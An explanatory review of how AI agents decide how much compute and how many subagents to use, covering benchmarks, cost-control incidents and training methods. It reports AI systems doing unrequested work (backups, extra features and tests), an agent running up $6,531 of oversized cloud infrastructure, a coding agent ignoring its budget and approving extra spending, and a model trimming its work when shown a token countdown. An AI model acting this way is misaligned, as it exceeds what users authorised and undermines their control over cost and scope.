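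Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives numbers for when to delegate, but not for how many subagents to start. It says that having ten or more files to explore, or three or more independent pieces of work, is a strong signal to use subagents. It recommends staying in the main conversation for small tasks, edits to the same file, and work where each step needs the full result of the previous one. It warns that defining too many specialist subagents makes Claude's automatic delegation less reliable.

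Anthropic recommends using the same subagent for several subtasks, so that it can reread its context from the cache at lower cost instead of starting again. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* adds that on coding tasks, letting the lead model continue while subagents run shortens the average job at similar quality and cost, although Fable 5.1 often waits for its subagents even when it can continue.

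Both guides recommend starting at high effort. At higher effort, Fable 5 can gather more context and deliberate longer than routine work needs, so Anthropic suggests medium or low effort for that work. At medium effort, Fable 5.1 roughly matches Fable 5 and costs less.

Lower effort doesn't necessarily stop a model from doing work that nobody requested. Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email or makes a backup copy of the code unasked. Fable 5.1 sometimes repairs nearby code, extends a feature beyond the request or adds more test files than the change needs. When Anthropic told Fable 5.1 to report such ideas instead of carrying them out, the extra changes and test code fell substantially, with no measurable change in how often it completed the task. If a lead model gives its subagents loose briefs, each of them could add unrequested work of this kind.

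### How ten lead models managed their subagents

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, compared ten lead models on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. They grouped the tasks by the skill that each one mainly tests:

- **Splitting the job:** competition mathematics, questions about collections of more than 24 documents, and downloading the right files from a site full of near-duplicates
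- **Delegating:** reviewing research papers from several perspectives, finding the cause of software failures, and a treasure hunt on a hidden map, where the lead model sends out scouts and carriers
- **Merging:** writing long survey articles and filling in tables from web searches

The lead model chose a role for each subagent and one of the same six fairly cheap models to fill it. It couldn't use the task's tools or answer by itself. This makes the lead models easier to compare, but SwarmBench can't test whether a lead model uses no subagents when it should, which Anthropic's early system failed to do. Gao and colleagues also didn't compare the lead models' choices with a fixed number of subagents.

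GPT-5.4 was the best lead model on six of the eight tasks, with an average score of 50.5 out of 100. The weakest lead model, Qwen3-30B, averaged 25.2. GPT-5-mini, one of the helpers available to it, scored nearly as high working alone (24.4) and did better than Qwen3-30B's team on five of the eight tasks.

A lead model with subagents can nevertheless outperform a single agent given the same amount of money. Gao and colleagues gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent as much money as a Haiku-led team spent, and let it revise its work until the money ran out. On long articles, its score rose from 26.2 to 31.3, but the team scored 40.5. The team also scored higher on document questions and web searches, but not on software failures. This is a fairer test than Anthropic's. However, Haiku's team could include other companies' models, so some of the advantage may come from mixing models rather than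 adding agents.

Spending more didn't reliably improve scores. Scores generally rose with cost in mathematics and file downloads, but on five of the other tasks some of the cheaper lead models scored nearly as high as the best. Qwen3-30B often cost more than the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and still did worse, so a low-priced lead model can still be expensive to use if it manages its subagents badly.

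### Running more subagents at once

The number of subagents running at once was a poor guide to the time saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues define the gain from parallel work as

(time spent in all model calls + time spent in all tool calls) / actual duration.

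If a lead model works for two minutes and five subagents then work in parallel for four minutes each, they do 22 minutes of work in six minutes, a speedup of about 3.7 times. The speedup is smaller if the lead model starts the subagents one by one, or if four of them finish early and it has to wait for the fifth.

However, this formula counts wasted work as a gain. If two of the five subagents do identical research, the gain is still 3.7, even though the team has done only 18 minutes of useful work. The formula compares the team with the same calls made one after another, but a single agent might have needed fewer calls. A lead model can therefore get a high gain by keeping its subagents busy, even if it didn't need all of them.

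Running subagents in parallel also doesn't necessarily improve the result. Gao and colleagues compared their parallel system with AOrchestra, which creates subagents in a similar way but runs them one at a time. With GPT-5.4 as the lead model in both, the parallel system scored 38.7 on web searches and AOrchestra 38.6. AOrchestra scored slightly higher on software failures. The parallel system did clearly better on document questions, 48.8 to 36.0, and somewhat better on long articles. The systems differ in other ways, so running subagents in parallel may not explain those gaps.

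### Whether merging is really the weakest skill

Gao and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and score the lead model from 0 to 100 on splitting, delegating and merging. Merging got the lowest scores overall, especially on long articles and web searches, and weaker lead models had particular trouble with it. Merging may be hardest because the lead model has to reconcile reports that overlap or disagree, often without having seen the evidence behind them.

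But these three scores depend entirely on the judge. Gao and colleagues compared its scores with a person's for 50 runs of each task and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.79, so the two agreed fairly well about which runs were better or worse at each skill. The correlations don't show that a 60 for merging means the same as a 60 for splitting, because they would be the same if the judge scored merging ten points too low in every run. The judge also has to infer much of the merging, since its instructions describe merging as reasoning that isn't visible as an explicit action. The claim that merging is the weakest skill is therefore less certain than the claim that GPT-5.4 was better at it than Qwen3-30B.

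The task scores depend less on a judge. A model helps grade mathematics, document questions, paper reviews and long articles, although in mathematics it only checks whether two answers are equivalent. For the other four tasks, the software compares the result with a reference answer or reads it from the final state of the game. Averaging the two groups separately gives a somewhat different ranking.

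| Lead model | All eight tasks | Four tasks with a model as judge | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 64.3 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 61.8 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 53.7 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.4 | 51.8 | 29.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.3 | 54.4 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 | 53.4 | 23.9 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 35.3 | 48.4 | 22.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
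| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 49.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 42.1 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4 comes first and Qwen3-30B last in both groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is second overall because of its scores on the judged tasks, and comes fifth on the others. Sonnet may be better at writing and reviewing, or the judge may be biased toward its style.

Written advice helped these lead models, as it had helped Anthropic's. Gao and colleagues had a model turn records of earlier runs into notes on how to divide the work, what to avoid and what each subagent was good at. The notes raised GPT-5.4's scores on all four tasks tested, by 0.3 to 6.5 points, and the information about the subagents mattered most. But the notes came from runs on the same benchmark, and they didn't always help with a different kind of task. Notes from document questions raised Haiku's score on long articles from 40.5 to 49.4 but cut its score on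 web searches from 19.1 to 11.4. A general rule about subagents could easily lower scores on some tasks in the same way.

### When an agent keeps spending

A poor choice of subagents usually wastes a few dollars, but an agent that can also rent computers can waste thousands. Wiggers's 2026 article for the software news site InfoQ, *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, describes an autonomous agent that set up $6,531 of oversized cloud infrastructure in 24 hours in May 2026. In a separate case, attackers used a three-person agency's stolen access keys to run Claude, leaving the agency with a $14,000 bill in a single day.

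Cloud billing is about a day behind, which was tolerable when people made the mistakes at human speed. At the agent's average rate of $272 an hour, spending passes $500 in less than two hours. If an alert set at $500 arrives a day late, the bill will already be about $7,000.

InfoQ reports that a practitioner named Schmidt advises setting limits before giving an agent any freedom. A company can block its accounts from launching expensive types of machine, so that an agent can rent only small ones, and can set up alerts that go out within minutes of a large launch. Budget alerts are then a last resort. A token limit would have helped little in the May case, because the bill was for infrastructure.

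Heavy spending doesn't always mean an agent is out of control. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Willison (2026) found this unsurprising because the company had presumably set the budget before coding agents became popular. Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. The limit protects the company's budget, but one runaway job could still use up an employee's monthly allowance for a tool.

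Vendors also added their own controls. Torii, which sells subscription-management software, counted five from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Google between June 18 and August 26, 2026. They include hard limits on OpenAI's API for a project or an organisation, and hard monthly caps on Gemini Enterprise.

### Why agents can't be left to enforce their own budgets

Instead of setting a hard cap, developers can tell the agent its budget and trust it to stop. Ramp Labs, part of the finance software company Ramp, tried this with a coding agent, but the agent consistently ignored the budget. The researchers then made the agent choose between approving more spending and halting whenever it reached a token limit. When approval was the default, the agent approved 97% of the time. Its reasons were coherent but reflected the wording of the prompt more than the state of the code.

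Showing a model its limit can also make it stop too soon. Anthropic warns that in very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally trims its work or suggests starting a new session, most often when the software shows it a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown, or else telling the model that it has plenty of room. The countdown measures context space rather than money, but the model's reaction suggests that a visible limit can distort the work without reliably controlling the cost.

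A hard cap limits the compute wasted when an agent gets stuck in a loop or a lead model starts 50 subagents for a simple question. But it can also cut off a difficult job that is nearly finished. When Willison (2026) asked Sonnet 5.5 at max effort to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the model used 128,000 tokens on thinking, reached the limit for a single request and produced no picture, at a cost of $1.28. At xhigh effort, it drew a good one for less than 6 cents.

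Running subagents in parallel can make this problem worse. In the example with 50 companies, the job costs $1.13, including about 21 cents for each of the five subagents. Suppose the user caps the job at 95 cents. If all five subagents run at once, the money runs out when each has done most of its searches but none has written its report, so the lead model has nothing to merge. If they run one after another, four finish, and the lead model can still afford to write up 40 companies, as long as it doesn't start the fifth subagent. Parallel subagents can lose less work if they save each fact to a shared file as they find it and a few cents are reserved for the lead model to put the table together.

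## Training models to choose how much to spend

Hard caps and written rules only limit the damage from poor spending choices, while training might improve the choices themselves. The models that did no better than chance when they picked their own effort level had only a prompt to guide them, and probably little or no training in making that choice. If rewarding a model for spending compute well teaches it to do so, then the poor choices came from a lack of training rather than a fixed limit.

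Small models have learned to choose how much compute to spend on math problems, and at least one of them does better than choosing at random. The evidence is weaker for systems that run whole jobs, mostly because the researchers left out the simplest comparisons.

### Choosing a reasoning mode with the first token

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to begin every answer with one of three words and write the rest in the mode that word names. "NoThink" means answering as quickly as possible, "Short" means brief reasoning and "Long" means extended reasoning. The same training shapes both the choice of mode and the reasoning, because there is no separate router.

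The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and shifts towards whatever earned the most reward. One round works like this:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same competition mathematics problem.
2. Software checks each final answer and gives it a score.
3. The software subtracts the group's average from each score.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average, including their opening word, become more likely, and answers below it become less likely.

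Kassenaar and colleagues ran 90 rounds with 128 problems in each. A wrong answer scored 0 in any mode, and an answer without a mode word scored −0.5. A correct answer scored 1.3 × 0.99984^L in NoThink mode, 1.2 × 0.99994^L in Short, and 1 in Long, where L is the number of tokens after the mode word.

| Tokens after the mode word | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
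| 1,500 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

NoThink pays best for answers of up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that.

Suppose the model answers an easy problem four times in NoThink mode, using 300 tokens each time, and four times in Long mode. If all eight answers are correct, the NoThink answers score 1.24 each and the Long ones 1.00, so the model shifts towards NoThink on problems like this. If only one of the four NoThink answers is correct on a harder problem, but all the Long answers are, NoThink averages 0.31 and Long averages 1.00, so the model shifts towards Long. This trains the model to use extra reasoning where it improves the odds of a correct answer, as the decision rule requires.

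These scores alone don't stop the model from writing "Short" and then reasoning at length. So during training, Kassenaar and colleagues capped NoThink at 1,024 tokens and Short at 3,000, and counted any answer that came after the cap as wrong.

### How training can collapse into one mode

A mode with a slight advantage early in training appears more often, so it earns more reward and appears even more often. Soon all eight answers use the same mode, so the software has no other mode to compare it with, and the model stops learning about the other modes.

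To prevent this, Kassenaar and colleagues forced two of the eight answers into each mode for the first 45 rounds. They also gave extra credit to correct answers in rarely used modes and took some away from wrong answers in overused ones. They exempted wrong Long answers from this penalty because it would have discouraged the model from using Long on the hard problems that suit it. The adjustment faded out before the end of training, and the model still used all three modes in the last round: NoThink 20% of the time, Short 32% and Long 47%.

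An earlier attempt, which used only Short and Long, without caps, on a number puzzle called Countdown, had failed because the model settled on a single mode within 30 to 50 rounds in every configuration. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens whether the puzzle was easy or hard, and extra tokens didn't help the model solve the puzzles it failed, so choosing between modes could improve almost nothing. Training can teach a model to allocate effort only on tasks where the amount of effort changes the result.

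### Did the trained choices beat random ones?

The researchers also trained three versions of the model that each always use a single mode. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per answer on three sets of problems: MATH-500, which resembles the training data; GSM8K, which is easier; and AIME, which is much harder. The last row is calculated from these results. It shows the accuracy of picking at random between two of the single-mode models, with the odds set so that the average answer is as long as when the model chooses its own mode.

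| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6%, 4,743 | 83.1%, 1,930 | 24.8%, 12,266 |
| Always NoThink | 66.8%, 1,096 | 75.7%, 336 | 12.1%, 3,768 |
| Always Short | 72.7%, 2,030 | 75.6%, 440 | 19.2%, 7,259 |
| Always Long | 80.2%, 4,507 | 83.7%, 1,665 | 26.4%, 11,881 |
| Model chooses | 78.2%, 2,810 | 78.1%, 459 | 24.9%, 10,716 |
| Random choice, same length | 75.1% | 76.4% | 24.5% |

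On MATH-500, the model used 41% fewer tokens than the original and lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. It beat random choice by about three points on MATH-500 and by nearly two on GSM8K. On AIME, where most problems need long reasoning, it was no better than random choice.

On GSM8K, the model used 76% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell by five percentage points, so it lost one correct answer for every 29,000 tokens saved. On MATH-500, which is harder, it lost one for every 138,000. At $10 per million tokens, the model saved 29 cents per lost answer on GSM8K and $1.38 on MATH-500. If a correct answer is worth a dollar to a user, the trade is worthwhile on MATH-500 but not on GSM8K.

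The model learned to sort problems by difficulty. After about 50 rounds, its NoThink and Short answers became more accurate than its Long ones because it was using those two modes for easier problems. It also used Long more often at each higher difficulty level of MATH-500, although it was never given those levels in training.

But this reward only partly separates hard problems from those where more effort helps. A wrong answer scores 0 whether it takes 200 tokens or 16,000, so the reward gives the model no incentive to stop early on a problem it can't solve. On AIME, the model failed three quarters of the problems and still used an average of 10,716 tokens on each.

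### Learning to skip

*ROI-Reasoning* describes a way to make giving up on a problem worthwhile. A 1.5-billion-parameter model must answer three mathematics problems in a fixed order with 1,024 tokens in total. Before each problem, it writes a tag that either predicts how many tokens it will need (under 256, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or marks the problem to be skipped.

The researchers had the model attempt problems several times. They kept the correct solutions, labelled each with the number of tokens it used, and labelled the problems the model never solved as ones to skip. They trained the model to imitate these examples, then used reinforcement learning to give it one point for each answer that was correct and had the right cost tag. Skipping a problem earns no points, but it leaves tokens for the remaining problems.

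The table shows the share of available points when the harder problems come early.

| Token budget | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 31% |
| 1,024 | 16% | 37% |
| 4,096 | 21% | 38% |

At 512 tokens, the trained model scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 450 times as many parameters. However, much of the gain from training has little to do with budgeting. Training raised the score by 26 points at the tightest budget, but it also raised it by 16 points at 4,096 tokens, where the model hardly needs to ration. The model had probably become better at solving the problems or at answering in the required form. Better use of scarce tokens could explain the remaining ten or so points, though some of those may come from writing shorter answers to everything.

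Another comparison tested a version without the tags for forecasting compute use, rewarded only for correct answers. At the budget used in training, it scored slightly higher than the version with tags, 40% to 37%. At 512 tokens, a budget neither version had trained on, it scored 23% and the version with tags scored 31%. Forecasting compute use seems to help most when the budget differs from the one used in training.

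The trained model's tags predicting token use matched its actual use 87–92% of the time, far better than forecasts made without training. But the tags cover only broad ranges, and the model writes the tag before the answer. It can therefore make the tag accurate by keeping the answer to the predicted length, and training rewards it for doing so. This helps the model stay within a budget, but it doesn't show that the model can predict how much reasoning a problem needs.

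The model also has to decide whether to skip problems before it has tried anything, so it can't start with a brief attempt at every problem, an approach that helped agents on programming tasks in *R³-Bench*.

### Rewriting the lead model's instructions

Running an agent on one job can cost a dollar or more, so training on thousands of jobs is expensive. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper method that improves the lead model's instructions without changing the model.

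In AOrchestra, the lead model delegates every subtask to a subagent. For each one, it writes the instructions, selects the background information, and picks the subagent's tools and model. Its prompt contains a price list and shows how many of its ten attempts remain. Ruan and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the lead model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the instructions over five rounds. In each round, the system made six runs. Claude read summaries of them, along with the success rate and total cost, and then rewrote the advice on which models to use and when to delegate. The version with the best balance of success and cost became the starting point for the next round.

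Ruan and colleagues compared the system before and after revision on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 72.12% to 75.15%, and the average cost per question fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The accuracy gain is only five more correct answers, which could easily be chance. They also don't state that the 30 runs used for revision came from outside the 165 questions, so some of the advice may be specific to those questions.

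The same paper contains a more demanding comparison, because it also gives results for subagents that all run on one model.

| Model for the subagents | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9% | $0.14 |
| Always GPT-5-mini | 67.3% | $0.28 |
| Always Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.5% | $0.91 |
| Always Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| Lead model chooses, original instructions | 72.1% | $0.70 |
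| Lead model chooses, revised instructions | 75.2% | $0.57 |

Always using Gemini 3 Flash would have answered eight more questions than the revised system, at about $4.50 for each extra answer. Randomly sending 66% of the questions to the all-Gemini version and the rest to the all-DeepSeek version would cost $0.57 on average and get 75.9% right. A random mix costing $0.70 would get 78.3% right. The original instructions therefore did about six points worse than random choice at the same cost, and the revision roughly matched it.

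Revising instructions is cheap. Thirty runs at $0.70 each cost $21, and saving 13 cents per question recovers that after about 160 questions, not counting the cost of Claude's own work.

Ruan and colleagues also trained a lead model directly, by having Qwen3-8B imitate 2,000 records of the much larger Gemini 3 Flash in the same role. With Gemini subagents, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GAIA rose from 56.97% to 68.48%, but its cost rose from $0.36 to $0.68 because it made 56% more attempts. It had learned to keep trying, and the training did not penalize extra attempts. Gemini 3 Flash leading a team of DeepSeek subagents did almost as well for $0.14.

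One run shows how hard it can be for a model to stop researching. The task was to find how many of twelve jade zodiac animals in a museum exhibition have a visible hand. By its seventh turn, the lead model had found a description implying that only the snake's hands are hidden, and had concluded that the answer was probably 11. It then started three more subagents to confirm this before it answered, and the whole run cost $3.06.

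### Training one model to split a job and assign the parts

*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide together whether to split a task and which model should do each part. At each turn, the trained model either answers directly or splits the task. It gives each part to one of nine commercial models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Claude Opus 4.6, and specifies the type of work, such as reasoning, reading a document or running code. It then reads the results and can plan again.

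Cui and colleagues sorted the training tasks by difficulty and discarded those that an early version of the model could already solve. For tasks that a stronger teacher model could solve, they trained the small model by imitation on 61,201 records from 38 public datasets. They used the 2,976 tasks that the teacher also failed for reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each.

In that stage, a correct answer earned

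1 − 0.1 × ĉ,

where ĉ is the cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to recent runs. The cheapest correct answer earned 1 and the dearest 0.9. A wrong answer could earn up to 0.1 for a plan in the right format, but its cost made no difference. Under this reward, moving from the cheapest plan to the dearest is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 80% to more than about 89%.

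The reward for the whole run gives little information about which turns were good. Cui and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately and compared its score with those of similar turns in other attempts at the same task.

They also hid the names of the nine models during training and shuffled their labels for each task. When an intermediate version could see the names, its accuracy rose by less than a point in each subject area, but its cost per query went from $0.16 to $0.82, apparently because it had learned to favour well-known, expensive models. A lead model that picks subagents by name could have the same bias.

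On 13 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, knowledge, reading and agent tasks, training improved accuracy and lowered cost.

| Version | Correct | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | $0.18 |
| After imitation | 61.3% | $0.17 |
| After basic reinforcement learning | 74.5% | $0.16 |
| Full method | 77.0% | $0.10 |

All four versions used the same nine models, prompt format and budget, so this is good evidence that the training itself helped. Part of the gain may come from better instructions to the workers or better final answers, rather than from better choices about how much compute to use.

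Cui and colleagues also compared Uno-Orchestra with 22 other systems. The best of these, AgentOrchestra, solved about 66% at $1.21 per query. It did slightly better than Uno-Orchestra on GAIA and on software repairs, though at about 12 times the average cost. AOrchestra solved about 63% at $0.99.

Cui and colleagues list direct use of Claude Opus among their baselines, but their main results table has no row for it or for random choice among the nine workers. One strong model might have done better alone. Uno-Orchestra solved 66.5% of its AIME problems, while in the effort-level experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6-terra alone solved 90% of a more recent set at low effort. That model is newer than any of the nine workers, so the comparison is only suggestive. Uno-Orchestra is clearly better than its untrained version and the other routers, but it may not be better than always using one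 strong model.

### How developers train effort settings

Developers of large models also use reinforcement learning to control how much their models reason, but they usually train the models to follow a setting that someone else chooses.

*Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, describes reinforcement learning in three areas (general, agentic and coding) at several effort levels. Research notes on *Kimi K3* count nine expert models, one for each combination of area and effort. The developers then merged the nine into a single model through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and is trained to bring them closer to what the relevant expert would have written. At launch, the model used max effort by default, with low and high to follow, according to Kimi (2026).

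This teaches the model how to work at each level but not how to choose the right level for a task. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, Kimi K3 did no better when it chose its own level than random allocation did.

*BudgetThinker* (2025) describes a way to control length more precisely, in which software inserts markers into the model's text to show what fraction of a token budget is left. The reward for length falls to zero once an answer exceeds the budget by a quarter. A model trained this way can keep to a limit, which many models can't do, but someone still has to set the limit.

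Other developers reward brevity without giving the model a specific limit. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot-control model rewarded both for correct answers and for using fewer tokens. During training, performance rose and the average number of reasoning tokens fell.

Very different policies can produce the same drop in average token use. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each of five easy tasks and 3,000 on each of five hard ones, for an average of 2,000. It can reach an average of 1,500 by cutting every answer by a quarter, or by using no tokens on the easy tasks and still using 3,000 on each hard one. The first policy may make it fail some hard tasks, while the second may not reduce its accuracy at all. A length penalty favours the second policy if the model discovers it, but trimming every answer is easier to learn because it doesn't require telling easy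 tasks from hard ones.

Training rewards usually count every correct answer equally, so V in the decision rule is the same for every task. Even a model that learns the best policy for such a reward learns only one tradeoff between tokens and success. But a one-line change to a payroll system may deserve a hundred times as much checking as a one-line change to a hobby website, and the two can look almost the same to a model. Training on equally weighted problems doesn't teach the model this difference. The user has to supply it, and an effort level is a crude way to do so.

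A developer could instead state the value of success in each training prompt, vary it between tasks, and reward the model for the value it earns minus a penalty for the compute it uses, including compute used on failed attempts. None of these systems does this. A model trained this way might also learn to use the points printed next to exam questions, which models without this training mostly ignored.

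### New tasks and larger models

Kassenaar and colleagues' model applied what it had learned to easier problems, but these were still mathematics problems with a single checkable answer. The model in *ROI-Reasoning* was trained on three problems at a time and could also handle four or five. For multiple-choice questions and programming, however, the researchers adapted the method to each subject separately, so those results show that the method works in other subjects but don't show that the learned judgement transfers to them.

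Uno-Orchestra has the best evidence of transfer. Cui and colleagues grouped their benchmarks by how much the tested skills overlap with the training data, and the system's lead over its competitors was largest where the overlap was smallest. However, the lead could have grown because the competitors' performance fell faster. The system also beat another trained router when both had to use mostly weaker workers, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on a few strong models.

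There is less evidence about the effect of model size. Cui and colleagues repeated their training with a 4-billion-parameter model. It nearly matched the 7-billion-parameter model after imitation training but gained less from reinforcement learning, especially on agent tasks. Larger models may learn more from such training, but the two models also come from different generations, which could explain the difference.

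A larger model may need different training tasks. GPT-5.6-terra gained only seven points on competition mathematics between low and xhigh effort, so a strong model has little to learn from those problems about when more effort helps, much as the small one had little to learn from Countdown. Long agent jobs offer more room for improvement, but their results vary from run to run, so the model needs many attempts to distinguish good choices from lucky ones. Kassenaar and colleagues used about 92,000 answers in training. The same number of agent runs at a dollar each would cost $92,000, which a large developer can easily afford but most users can't.

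A large model built to manage subagents may still manage them poorly. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced Agent Swarm, in which the model divides a complex task among subagents that work in parallel. Yet Kimi K2.5 came second to last among the lead models in *SwarmBench*. That test used different software from Kimi's own, so the model may have learned to manage subagents in ways that suit Kimi's software but waste money elsewhere.
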